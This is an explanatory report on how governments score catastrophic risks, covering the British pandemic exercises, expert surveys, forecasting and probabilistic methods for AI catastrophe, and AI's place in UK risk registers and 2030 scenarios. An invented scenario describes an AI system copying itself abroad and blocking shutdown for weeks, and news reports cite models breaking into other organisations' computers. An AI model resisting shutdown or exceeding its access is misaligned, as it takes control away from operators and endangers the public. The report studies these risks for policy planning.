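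Early findings from Pegasus fed into the Pandemic Preparedness Strategy of March 2026, which sets out how the government will improve its pandemic capabilities by 2030. The Cabinet Office aims to publish its report on the exercise in winter 2026. Until then, outsiders cannot tell whether Britain could now trace and isolate people on a large scale, which is the most important thing to find out. After Exercise Alice, officials knew what they needed to do but did not do it, so giving each action from Pegasus a named owner and a deadline will matter more than the list of actions itself.

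### Checking 23 response capabilities

In 2026 the government also carried out a National Capabilities Assessment, an internal check of 23 response capabilities. For the first time, it set up a dedicated red team to challenge the results, with support from the Government Office for Science. A red team can ask whether a plan exists, whether anyone has used it, and whether two capabilities depend on the same few specialists. Such questions might have exposed the missing SARS plan.

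Officials assess capabilities against the reasonable worst-case scenarios in the national planning assumptions, so the assessment misses anything the scenarios leave out. Before 2020, officials using the two disease scenarios could have rated Britain's contact tracing as fully adequate, because the country had enough tracers for an outbreak of 2,000 cases. The red team therefore needs permission to challenge the scenarios as well as the capabilities.

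The Cabinet Office says it is dealing with "systemic findings" from the assessment but has not said what they are. There are good reasons not to publish a list of the country's weak points, but secrecy can also hinder local planning. The national association of local councils did not learn of Exercise Alice until 2022, and its chief executive told the Inquiry that knowing about quarantine earlier would have changed local plans. The government is also setting up panels of outside experts to examine its plans for the worst emergencies, and it ran a pilot in December 2025. These panels may provide some of the independent criticism that an internal team cannot.

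### A wider method or a different one?

Hallett asked for six changes to the way Britain assesses risk. By October 2026 the government had made some progress on all of them.

| What Hallett asked for | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| A range of scenarios for each risk | More kinds of disease, but still one reasonable worst case for each risk |
| Prevention as well as consequences | The health agency considers existing and likely future countermeasures when it estimates likelihood |
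| Combined risks | One combined winter scenario in the health assessment, and a new digital tool for exploring risks that coincide |
| Long-term risks | A separate analysis of chronic risks |
| Effects on vulnerable people | New guidance for departments since November 2025 |
| The country's actual capabilities | An internal assessment of 23 capabilities, with a red team |

Most of this widens the old method. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) still compares risks by likelihood and impact, and departments still write the scenarios for the risks they own. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* called for ending the lead-department system for emergencies that affect the whole country and putting the Cabinet Office in charge of preparing for them. The government has strengthened the Cabinet Office's role but kept the system. The capabilities assessment departs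 most clearly from the old method, because it measures what the country can do instead of how bad the disaster would be.

The Cabinet Office is now reviewing its method and considering several scenarios for each risk. It plans to introduce changes from 2027, about six years after the Academy recommended them. A new Lords committee on national resilience is due to report by 30 November 2026, according to the Hazards Forum (2026), which was invited to give evidence.

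Adding scenarios will make little difference if planners still take each planning figure from whichever scenario is worst. For example, adding two milder influenza pandemics will leave every target the same. Officials would learn more from scenarios that differ in how a disease spreads, how long people are infectious before they feel ill, and whether isolation works, because each of these differences could require a capability that the worst case does not.

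## Estimating the likelihood and impact of AI catastrophe, 2022 to 2026

Assessors have to score every scenario in a national risk assessment. British assessors could base their estimate of the likelihood of an influenza pandemic on the four that had occurred in a hundred years. No AI catastrophe has happened, so assessors have to rely on expert judgement, models, or a mixture of the two. Researchers tried all three approaches between 2022 and 2026, and some of their estimates differed by a factor of more than 200.

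### RAND's comparison of six catastrophes

In 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which required the homeland security secretary and the head of FEMA to coordinate an assessment of risks that could set back or end civilisation. They asked for help from a research centre that RAND runs for the department. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) compared AI with five other hazards.

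| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet | One about 300 metres wide every 100,000 years or so | Craters and observations of nearby objects |
| Supervolcano | One supereruption every 15,000 years or so | Geological record, with gaps |
| Climate change | Less than a 1% chance of warming above 4°C | Good for the near term, weaker for later decades |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones |
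| Severe pandemic | Rising for natural pandemics, no overall figure | Strong for natural pandemics, poor for engineered ones |
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Little data and little rigorous modelling |

A register could use the first two rows directly. They imply about a 0.03% chance of a supereruption and a 0.005% chance of the asteroid within five years. The 2017 British register left out risks below 0.005%. The AI row contains nothing an official could plot on a matrix.

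RAND's team gave two reasons for not making probabilities the main result. First, the evidence for several hazards is so thin that the team would have had little confidence in a probability from any source, including a structured survey of experts. Second, the probabilities would have rested on very different kinds of evidence. Geologists estimate the rate of supereruptions from rocks, while estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war are mostly opinions about how leaders behave. A single ranking would hide that difference, which was Vlek's objection to the Dutch likelihood scores.

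The team instead asked the same questions about every hazard: how it could unfold, what harm it would do, what people could do about it, and how good the evidence was. Writing out the sequence of events shows which steps experts understand and where a government could intervene. Robert Lempert, lead author of the 2003 RAND study on deep uncertainty, was on the team, and the team's advice on AI is similar to his earlier work.

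Willis and colleagues were more willing to describe impact, which they divided into four categories: deaths, damage to ecosystems, damage to economies and governments, and loss of human well-being, which includes people's health and control over their surroundings. The last category matters for AI because people could lose control of their future without dying. The scale for deaths runs from "millions or fewer" to billions in tenfold steps, well beyond the top of the Dutch scale.

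The report lists response and recovery options for every hazard except AI, where it calls the question "not applicable" because the pathways and outcomes are so uncertain. That is hard to accept, since capability-based planning exists for cases where planners don't know which disaster to expect. For example, hospitals without working computers need paper records whether the cause is an AI system or a solar storm.

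### Asking experts and testing them

Other researchers ran surveys despite RAND's doubts about them. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining and combining experts' judgements, usually as numbers with ranges. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor to sway the others. The later rounds also show which disagreements arose only because experts had read the question differently.

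In the IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", each expert privately gives a lowest, highest and best estimate and states how likely the truth is to lie within that range. The group then openly debates the anonymous results, everyone makes a second private estimate, and the organisers average the second estimates.

Both methods usually give every expert equal weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed an alternative that weights experts by tested accuracy. He asks them questions whose answers he knows but they don't. For each question, they give a middle value and a range that they are 90% sure contains the true answer. A well-calibrated expert's ranges should miss the true answer on about two out of 20 questions.

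Suppose expert A's ranges miss four times and expert B's miss ten times, with both misses and hits split evenly above and below the middle value. Cooke's calibration score is roughly the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do this badly by chance. It is about 0.6 for A and 0.0001 for B. An expert's weight also depends on how narrow the ranges are, because a range from zero to infinity would always contain the true value but be useless. But B's ranges would have to be extraordinarily narrow to make up for that score.

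This method needs test questions that resemble the real one. For volcanoes, Cooke can ask about measurements from past eruptions. For AI, he could ask how a model will perform on next year's tests, but someone could answer that very well and still be wrong about whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

Waiting does little to show which forecasters are right. Suppose one puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% in any five-year period and another at 2%. After five years without a catastrophe, the evidence favours the first by a ratio of only 1.02 to 1. It would take about 780 years without one for the ratio to reach 20 to 1.

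### Forecasters against AI experts

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. It brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions. Participants made forecasts alone, then argued in teams for several months, and could win prizes for persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy.

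Lohn (2026) notes in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%. The AI experts' median was about 3%. The two groups argued for months and read each other's reasons, but the gap barely narrowed.

The institute then tried a smaller group, choosing 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. At the start, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 25%, and the sceptics' was 0.1%. After eight weeks of discussion, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. The sceptics thought a very bad outcome was much more likely over the next thousand years than in this century, so part of the dispute was about timing.

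The superforecasters' record, which is a reason to favor their estimates, looks worse on AI. In 2022 they gave AI about a 2% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the experts gave it about 9%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The institute found no clear link between participants' accuracy on the tournament's short-term questions and how dangerous they had said AI was. In 2026 it said that recent test results suggested the median member of the standing panel of AI experts it surveys was still substantially underestimating progress.

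Forecasters who underestimated AI progress did not necessarily underestimate the danger, because better AI can help defenders too. But a forecaster who expected current AI models to arrive in 2035 presumably also expected governments to have until then to prepare. That is a reason to raise the lower estimates somewhat, though nobody can say by how much.

### A panel of 272 experts

National registers cover the next five years, so surveys about 2100 are of limited use for them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) covers the right period, the years up to 2030. It reports a three-round Delphi study, run from September to November 2025, with 272 experts in 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds. The study covered 24 AI risks, from loss of privacy to AI-enabled weapons. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100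 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

They did this twice, once assuming that governments and companies carried on as before, and once assuming that they took "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures against the risks. The table shows the average chance of catastrophic harm for four of the 24 risks.

| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
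| AI systems with dangerous abilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Without new measures, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Even with those measures, every risk had at least a 5% chance.

These numbers are less startling given how broadly catastrophe is defined. It includes more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or grave damage to something like democracy. Britain's government alone spent more than £376 billion on Covid-19. An expert who allocated 20 points to catastrophe may therefore have been thinking of an expensive cyberattack. Treating $100 billion as equivalent to a million deaths also implies a value of $100,000 per death. At the nearly £2 million per death that British assessors used in 2016, $100 billion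 is equivalent to about 40,000 deaths.

The tournament defined an AI catastrophe much more strictly, as one that killed about 800 million people. Its participants put the chance of that by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%. Saeri and colleagues say their results are broadly consistent with those of forecasting platforms, to within a factor of ten. But the forecast they cite is about AI causing 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses, so it supports their figures only for the less deadly kind of catastrophe.

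The survey method may also have raised the figures. Psychologists have found that people who are unsure tend to spread their probability across all the boxes on a form. With five boxes, an even spread puts 20% in the top one. An average is also sensitive to a few very worried people. If 90 experts say 3% and ten say 80%, the average is 10.7%, more than three times the figure that most of them gave. Experts who agree to a long survey about AI risks, and who rate only their own specialities, may also be more worried than their colleagues.

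Saeri and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems and describe the numbers as a summary of what experts believe. They also warn against adding the risks together. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If all 18 descriptions referred to the same disaster, it would be 10%. The actual chance could be anywhere in between, because some of the risks overlap, such as AI-enabled weapons and AI systems with dangerous abilities.

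The difference between the two scenarios may be more useful than either set of estimates. The experts thought that sensible measures would cut the two largest risks by more than 40%. A British risk matrix would not show the improvement from 21.5% to 12%, because both figures fall in its 5% to 25% class. The experts did not have to say which measures they meant, so each may have imagined a different policy. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026), a smaller RAND study, surveyed 24 American experts on that question.

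An earlier survey, *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022), asked experts to rate the likelihood and impact of 47 conditions, such as a sudden leap in AI abilities, to combine their scores into whole futures. The conditions fell into 14 groups, and taking one from each gave 15,116,544 possible futures before the researchers removed inconsistent combinations. They scored each pair of conditions by averaging the ratings, which can't give the likelihood that both will happen. If one condition has a 50% chance and an independent one has 10%, the average is 30%, but the chance of both is 5%. The method is more useful for finding futures that nobody had thought of than for judging which ones officials should expect.

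### From a test result to a disaster

A survey asks experts to estimate the overall risk directly. Engineers prefer to break a disaster into steps and estimate each one, as the American bioterrorism assessment of 2006 did. This method, called probabilistic risk assessment, developed in the Apollo space programme and the nuclear industry.

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* why this method is harder to apply to an AI system. Nobody can break one down into components with known failure rates. It may also fail in ways its designers never considered, and an update can change how it behaves. They compare assessing an AI system to assessing a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running.

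Their framework has three parts. Assessors first work through a list of an AI system's features, including what it can do, what it knows and what it has access to, and ask what harm each might cause. This makes them less likely to study only the famous dangers. They then trace pathways from those features to harm in society, and from harms back to possible causes. Finally, they place the likelihood and severity of each pathway in broad bands, often a factor of ten wide, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook turns the results into a report card for the system.

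Test results improve some of the estimates, and the pathways show which tests are worth running. SaferAI, a French non-profit, published risk models of this kind for cyberattacks in late 2025. They divide an attack into steps, use AI models' test scores to estimate how much the AI would help attackers, and simulate the total harm.

In a hypothetical example of such a chain, an AI model completes 40% of a set of simulated break-ins. Analysts want to know the chance that criminals will use it to shut down a country's payment system in the next five years, at a cost of £20 billion.

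| Step | Best estimate |
|---|---|
| Groups that try | 10 |
| Chance that a group breaks in | 4% |
| Chance that a break-in causes a national shutdown | 5% |
| Expected number of shutdowns | 0.02 |

The result is about a 2% chance of a shutdown and an expected loss of £400 million. The test gave 40%, but the analysts cut that to 4% because real defenders fight back and the test's targets did not. That adjustment is a guess, and it lowers the result tenfold. Lohn gives a more alarming example of the gap between test results and real-world risk. In one study, AI models recommended using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises, but the figure does not show how far human leaders would follow such advice.

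Suppose each of the three estimates could be three times too high or too low, which is about the width of a factor-of-ten band. If the errors are independent, they will partly cancel, and the chance of a shutdown is probably between 0.3% and 13%. That range spans three of the five British likelihood classes. If the errors all go the same way, perhaps because the analysts misjudged how quickly defenders would adopt AI themselves, the range is 0.07% to 42%, which spans all five.

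A perfect test of how often groups break in would remove one of the three errors, but the likely range would still be 0.4% to 9% and span the same three classes. More testing therefore helps most when it measures the least certain step, which is often one about people.

Comparisons are less affected by these errors. If the AI model triples the chance of a break-in and changes nothing else, it triples the risk, whatever the other two numbers are. That can help a government decide whether to restrict a model. But for a national register, officials need the total risk, and that estimate is less reliable. It also leaves out every route to a shutdown that nobody thought to include. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that nobody can list the possible disasters from the most advanced AI, so analysts should invent scenarios systematically before they assign losses and probabilities.

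The method works less well for loss of control than for crime. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) applies the terrorism formula (threat × vulnerability × consequence) to AI and notes that AI could increase all three at once. If each doubled, the risk would be eight times as large. But with loss of control, poor oversight of an AI system is a vulnerability that can also create the threat, so multiplying separate estimates of the two makes even less sense than it does for terrorism.

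The report also describes three camps, which see AI as an overhyped product, a powerful but normal technology like electricity, or a step towards autonomous systems that could escape control. People in different camps would put different steps in the chain, and more careful estimates of the numbers cannot correct a chain with the wrong steps. Bates admits in *Dissolving AI Risk*, an essay on uncertainty about the numbers in such models, that its results hold only under specific assumptions about the models' structure.

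### Loss of control on the Dutch scale

Impact should be easier to score, since assessors can assume that the disaster happens. The following scenario is invented, and its scores are illustrative, not official.

An AI system that maintains software for Dutch banks, hospitals and power companies copies itself to servers in several countries. Its developer tries and fails to shut it down. For six weeks the system blocks attempts to remove it, while payments and electricity fail intermittently. About 3,000 people die, mostly because hospitals cannot treat them in time, and the damage comes to €80 billion. Engineers finally regain control, but cannot be sure they have found every copy.

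| Criterion | Class | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | X | 0 |
| International position | C | 9 |
| Deaths | D | 27 |
| Injury and illness | C | 9 |
| Basic necessities | D | 27 |
| Economy | E | 81 |
| Nature | X | 0 |
| Daily life | E | 81 |
| Democratic system | C | 9 |
| Fear, anger and unrest | E | 81 |
| **Average** | | **32.4** |

Three criteria reach the top class. The economic score follows from the €50 billion threshold, while the other two depend on judgement. With equal weights, the total is slightly higher than the severe pandemic's 28.4 in the earlier example, although the pandemic kills more than four times as many people. The method works fairly well for this version, which resembles a very bad cyberattack.

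The scale is poorly suited to the AI catastrophes that worry people most. One that killed everyone in the Netherlands could score at most 81, two and a half times as much as six weeks of power cuts and failed payments. AI systems might also gradually take over the work of government until elected politicians could no longer overrule them. If nobody died and the economy kept growing, that scenario might score 8.1, the same as any other that wrecked democracy and did no other harm, and slightly less than the mildest Lyme disease scenario. The scale has no criterion for irreversible harm, though RAND's categories allow for a permanent loss of people's control over their lives.

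The likelihood score fails sooner, because Dutch experts must first choose between the percentage scale for accidents and the verbal scale for deliberate acts. No human intends this disaster, which suggests the percentage scale, but the system works to stop people from removing it, which suggests the verbal scale. On the verbal scale, experts would probably call the scenario conceivable and choose C, or D if they counted test results as indications.

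The percentage scale would require each expert to give a number. An expert who thinks like the sceptics might say 0.02%, which is class A ("highly unlikely"), while one who thinks like the Delphi panel might say 10%, which is class D ("likely"). The Dutch rule takes the most common answer as the expected class. If 12 people in a group of 22 choose A and ten choose D, the official answer is A, but it becomes D if two of the 12 switch to D. The choice of experts would then more or less determine the score.

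The estimated likelihood depends as much on how broadly the experts define the cluster of similar events as on who is on the panel. An event would be very likely if the cluster included any AI system disobeying its operators for an hour, and far less likely if it included only systems that nobody could ever stop. Experts can agree on which floods are similar because they have seen many floods, but they have no comparable experience of AI catastrophes.

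The guide does allow them to record the full range, from A to D. The scenario would then appear on the diagram as a long bar across most of the likelihood scale. This would accurately reflect what experts know, and officials could still see that the impact was among the worst shown.

### The argument over rough numbers

Lohn thinks that asking for a probability is part of the problem. He imagines a die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. Judging by those sides, the chance of rolling a star is one in three, but the whole die could have anywhere from one to four stars. He calls one-sixth the Belief in a star, which measures the evidence for it. He calls four-sixths the Plausibility, which is one minus the evidence against it, and the gap between the two is ignorance.

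He would therefore ask an expert for three numbers that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. A forecast of 25% could mean 0.25, 0.75 and 0, from someone who claims to understand the whole question. It could also mean 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, from someone who knows almost nothing and leans slightly towards safety. A minister should treat the two experts very differently, but can't distinguish them using a survey that collects only the 25%.

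This is an improvement, but it does not remove the difficulty. Lohn suggests that analysts could weight an expert's answer by the expert's reliability, for example 30%, and count the rest as ignorance. Somebody has to estimate that reliability, and the only available tests are on short-term questions. The minister still has to decide what to do when Belief is 0.1% and Plausibility is 99.7%.

The LessWrong essay *unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities* supports the use of numbers in general but raises a more basic objection to these probabilities. A published figure for AI extinction partly reflects its author's starting opinion, because people who disagree have no stream of evidence comparable to the measurements that bring engineers into agreement about a bridge.

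Defenders of rough numbers can accept all this and still argue, as Bayesians do, that any spending decision implies some odds. Writing the figure down at least lets others challenge it. Two officials may agree that a catastrophe is "unlikely" without realizing that one means 20% and the other 0.1%. RAND's refusal to give a number was reasonable for a report that compared hazards, but a finance ministry then has to make up its own.

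The dispute matters less for some decisions than for others. If exercises costing €20 million over five years would shorten the crisis in the Dutch scenario enough to prevent a tenth of the €80 billion in damage, they are worth the money when the chance of the crisis is above 0.25%. Backup systems for payments and hospitals might cost €2 billion and prevent half the damage, which makes them worthwhile above 5%. At a 10% chance, both are worth buying; at 1%, only the exercises are; and at 0.1%, neither is. Officials who disagree about whether the chance is 1% or 10% can therefore start the exercises now while they debate the backup systems.

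## AI in national risk registers and government scenarios, 2023 to 2026

Crisis exercises are more likely to get funding if the crisis they prepare for appears in the national risk assessment, where every risk has an owner and feeds into emergency planning. The British government classes AI as a chronic risk, which keeps it off the public risk matrix. It has written separate scenarios about where the technology might lead by 2030.

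### How AI became a chronic risk

The UK government first limited its risk register to acute risks in 2023, according to Professional Security's *uk risk register digest*. The Royal Academy of Engineering had recommended separating acute from chronic risks, and the University of Sheffield's *Cabinet Office publishes National Risk Register* names AI and climate change among the chronic risks that officials separated out. The Cabinet Office reasoned that emergency planners would find the register easier to use if it covered only discrete events that need an emergency response, and that chronic risks needed their own process.

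That process produced its first public result, the Chronic Risks Analysis, two years later in July 2025. AI is one of its 26 entries, listed under technology and cyber security. The UK Government explained that scoring likelihood and impact works less well for systemic risks that last for years. Officials therefore gathered evidence on each risk and asked academics to challenge it. They used existing scenarios and workshops to imagine how each risk might develop, then identified which chronic and acute risks were most likely to affect each other.

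The result is more like a briefing than a plan. It gives examples of measures against each risk but warns that these may not be current policy. The government encourages organisations to pick several chronic risks, perhaps at random, combine them in a short story and follow the consequences for up to 20 years. In the government's example, AI-designed ransomware makes cyberattacks more frequent and severe while a skills shortage prevents firms from hiring enough people to defend themselves. A company could discover a real weakness this way but would not learn how much to spend on fixing it.

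The government plans to publish a new analysis before the end of this Parliament, which could last until mid-2029. The AI entry might be four years old by then. That interval is reasonable for demographic change, which is also on the list, but very long for AI.

In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next national risk register would include loss-of-control scenarios. In his written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, the Cabinet Office minister Jarvis (2026) replied that the 2025 register referred to AI as a chronic risk and that the technology department's own AI risk register included loss of control. He did not say whether the next national register would. So somebody in government has written such scenarios, but emergency planners outside government cannot use them unless the department shares them.

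The technology department was no more forthcoming about its methods. When asked how adequate the department's risk modelling was for the most advanced AI, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, described the work of the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests AI models, but did not say whether the modelling was adequate.

### What the 2026 register scores

The UK's National Risk Register of July 2026 has seven new risks, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026). They include cyberattacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems, which the Cabinet Office linked to the rapid spread of more sophisticated AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that all three have a likelihood of 5% to 25% and a "moderate" impact, which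 means up to 200 deaths and a cost in the hundreds of millions of pounds.

The new entry on democratic interference covers attacks on election systems, intimidation of candidates and voters, leaks of stolen information, and a decline in the quality of online information. AI could contribute to most of these. The government's annual resilience report treats AI deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) as a longer-term challenge, so they count as a chronic risk in general and as part of an acute risk during an election.

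In all these cases AI makes a familiar danger worse. Neither the announcement nor the UK Government's guide to the register mentions a scored risk in which an AI system itself causes the emergency, which suggests that the public register has no separate score for an acute AI risk. The classified assessment may differ, since the guide says the government leaves some highly sensitive areas out of the public version.

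The closest substitute is probably another new entry, "digital resilience failure", which draws on the global IT outage of July 2024. According to Infosecurity Magazine, such a failure could shut down communications, transport, emergency services and financial systems, with moderate to catastrophic impact. Many of the preparations for it would also help if an AI system disrupted the same services. But the engineers who repaired the damage in 2024 had no opponent, whereas an AI system outside anyone's control might undo their repairs or copy itself elsewhere.

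### What the label changes

Each acute risk has an owner and a scenario that can determine the figures responders use for planning. Chronic risks, including AI, enter emergency planning mainly through the acute risks. At each update, the owner of an acute risk must show how chronic risks affect it.

Likelihood scores can hide much of AI's effect on risk. If AI doubled the chance of a major cyberattack from 8% to 16%, the score would stay at 4. If AI added one percentage point to the likelihood of each of ten risks, none of them might move to a higher class, yet the chance that AI causes at least one of these emergencies would be almost 10%, assuming they were independent. If one AI system could cause several at once, no single entry would describe the result.

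The British system could handle this as it handles climate change, which is a chronic risk with separate acute entries for the floods and heatwaves it makes worse. Similarly, antimicrobial resistance is a chronic risk, while outbreaks of infectious disease are acute. AI-assisted cyberattacks already fit this pattern. A sudden loss of control could also become a separate acute risk, with AI in general remaining a chronic one.

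Uncertainty justifies lower confidence in an AI score, but it is a weak reason for leaving AI out of the risk matrix. The best argument against adding AI is that nobody agrees on the event to score, so the matrix would show a guess alongside well-studied floods. However, the 2026 matrix already includes a "nuclear miscalculation" between other countries, which also has no useful frequency record, and a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen. Officials do have more to go on for those risks, since they know what nuclear weapons do and how past pandemics spread.

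The UK government has begun to describe loss of control as an emergency. In October 2026 it announced work on how to respond to serious incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out complex tasks with little supervision. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warns that such an incident could unfold faster and spread more widely than those governments are designed to handle. This description is very close to the government's definition of an acute risk.

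Later in the year, ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reported that Prime Minister Andy Burnham had told a committee of MPs that the world was nearing a "dangerous tipping point" as AI advanced towards systems that could build themselves without human control. That risk seems to be more than a slow erosion of the country's security.

### The horizon and the floor

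Critics have blamed AI's absence on two inclusion rules: a two-year horizon and a minimum likelihood of one event in 100,000 years. Both figures have a basis in British practice, but neither rule excludes AI from the current register.

The two-year horizon applies only to malicious risks. The Cabinet Office lengthened the horizon for other risks to five years in the 2023 edition. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan 2026 Implementation Report* (2026) describes the period as "the next two to five years", which combines the two horizons. Officials would therefore assess a criminal's use of AI over two years and an accidental loss of control over five. The five-year horizon runs to 2031, beyond the end of the government's AI scenarios.

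Jarvis (2025) stated the rule more strictly in *Climate Change*, saying the register covers events "likely to occur" in that period. He can't have meant this literally, because the likelihood scale includes risks with less than a 0.2% chance of occurring.

The floor matches the 2017 register's minimum of 1 in 20,000 over five years, or about 1 in 100,000 per year. The 2026 guide gives no minimum, and its lowest class is "below 0.2%". But the guide still excludes "highly unlikely extremes" from each reasonable worst-case scenario, so assessors can reject the most extreme version of a risk.

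On most published estimates, an AI catastrophe would have been likely enough to meet even the old probability floor of 0.005%. Participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament put the chance that AI would kill about 800 million people by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%. The bottom of that range is twice the floor, and a smaller disaster would be more likely.

The horizon can still affect the score, especially if the danger is growing. If the chance of a serious AI incident is 0.1% this year and doubles every year, the cumulative chance is about 0.3% over two years and 3% over five. The incident would then score 2 for likelihood over the two-year horizon used for malicious risks and 3 over the five-year horizon.

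Model capabilities are changing within these periods. ITPro reports that the AI Security Institute found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months, and later that the doubling time had fallen to under five months. At one doubling every five months, the tasks would become about 28 times longer in two years. Assessors' estimate of the likelihood of an attack at the start of the period could therefore soon be badly out of date, although attacks would not necessarily become 28 times as likely, because defenders use AI too.

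### The Netherlands and the United States

Other countries have placed AI differently in their risk assessments. In 2019, Dutch analysts noted disruption by autonomous systems, which is closer to loss of control than the British cyber entries are, because nobody has to intend the harm. The Dutch could also score AI's gradual effects in a process scenario, or describe an AI danger as a latent threat or wild card without giving it a likelihood.

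RAND's 2024 American assessment compared AI directly with nuclear war and pandemics. But it gave no likelihood or response options for AI, so officials could not use it to decide which measures to pay for.

Britain could borrow from both by writing a loss-of-control scenario with an owner and an impact score, and either leaving the likelihood blank or giving a very wide range. Planners could then test their response capabilities against the scenario without claiming to know how likely it is. However, ministers might find a blank easier to ignore than a poor estimate.

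### How 32 futures became five

While risk assessors kept AI off the matrix, the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, was exploring it with scenarios. It wrote the first set for Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023, but the government did not publish them until April 2025. The office's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) warns that experts developed and reviewed them quickly and that parts might soon become dated.

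The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes how the office built its scenarios using workshops and morphological analysis, a method for finding which combinations of uncertain factors make sense together. More than 70 experts contributed. The team first chose five uncertainties that would matter a great deal to the future of AI: how capable it becomes, who has access to it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how far countries cooperate. It then gave each uncertainty two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which produced 32 combinations.

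The next step was to test every outcome against every other and remove combinations that did not fit together. Five uncertainties form ten pairs, and each pair has four combinations of outcomes, which makes 40 judgements. This takes much less work than writing 32 stories. If the experts decided that very weak AI could not also be very widely used, they could remove eight of the 32 futures at once. In practice the team reduced the 32 futures to 13, and the experts voted for the five they thought most varied and informative.

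The finished scenarios had scores from 1 (low) to 5 (high) on each uncertainty:

| 2023 scenario | Access | Safety | Capability | Cooperation | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI "Wild West" | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

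AI is unsafe in both of the chosen scenarios where access is wide and fairly safe in all three where it is narrow, and the method makes it easy to see that the other combinations were left out. An official who used only this set could conclude that keeping AI in the hands of a few companies would make it safe, but events in 2026 suggest otherwise. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* describes how models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers, even though both companies control access to their leading systems.

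### Five scenarios for 2030

The June 2026 edition, which the office wrote with the AI Security Institute and the technology department, has six uncertainties because the team separated job losses from the use of AI. Six uncertainties, each on a five-point scale, allow 15,625 combinations, and the edition describes five of them.

| 2026 scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | Security | Economy |
|---|---|---|---|
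| Slow Burn | Outperforms humans at a minority of cognitive tasks | Most harms contained | Little growth, job losses in certain sectors |
| Open Frontier | Same as Slow Burn | Many harms hard to contain | Modest growth, considerable job losses |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most humans at most cognitive tasks | Mostly secure, with international standards | Boom, many new roles |
| Transformation Economy | Same as Augmented Growth | Relatively strong | Widespread job losses, profits mostly go abroad |
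| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Severe risks from AI that does not act as intended | Strong growth, widespread job losses |

Take-Off adds a case missing from the earlier set, in which a few developers race each other, neglect safety and produce dangerous systems even though access is narrow. The office also warns that AI operating outside human control could do significant harm without any dramatic improvement in model capability, so planners should consider that danger under other scenarios too.

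The office gives no likelihoods, which it considers out of scope. It argues that under deep uncertainty, more data cannot resolve the uncertainty. That seems too strong, because by 2026 new evidence had ruled out some outcomes, even if it could not establish the odds of the rest. In 2023 it was plausible that AI would improve only a little by 2030, as in the AI Disappoints scenario. By 2026 the office itself reported that AI systems already outperformed experts in some domains, which makes that scenario unlikely.

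The office chose the five scenarios for their variety and says that the real future will mix elements of several, so success in four of them does not give a policy an 80% chance of working.

### Stress-testing one policy

To stress-test a policy, officials ask how it would perform in each scenario and how they would have to change it. The office leaves all British government intervention out of the scenarios so that departments can add their own, though it admits that the government would in reality act before 2030. This omission is less of a problem than the one in the influenza scenario because officials are expected to add the countermeasures.

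One example is a rule requiring hospitals, banks, power companies and other essential services to report serious AI incidents and near misses within 24 hours. The government said in October 2026 that it would look at near-miss reporting, but it has not settled the details. The judgements in this table are illustrative.

| Scenario | How the rule might perform | Possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Few serious incidents, so it costs more than it achieves | Keep the form short |
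| Open Frontier | Reveals attacks early, but the number of reports overwhelms officials | Sort reports automatically |
| Augmented Growth | Works well, because staff still supervise most AI tasks | Share reports with other countries |
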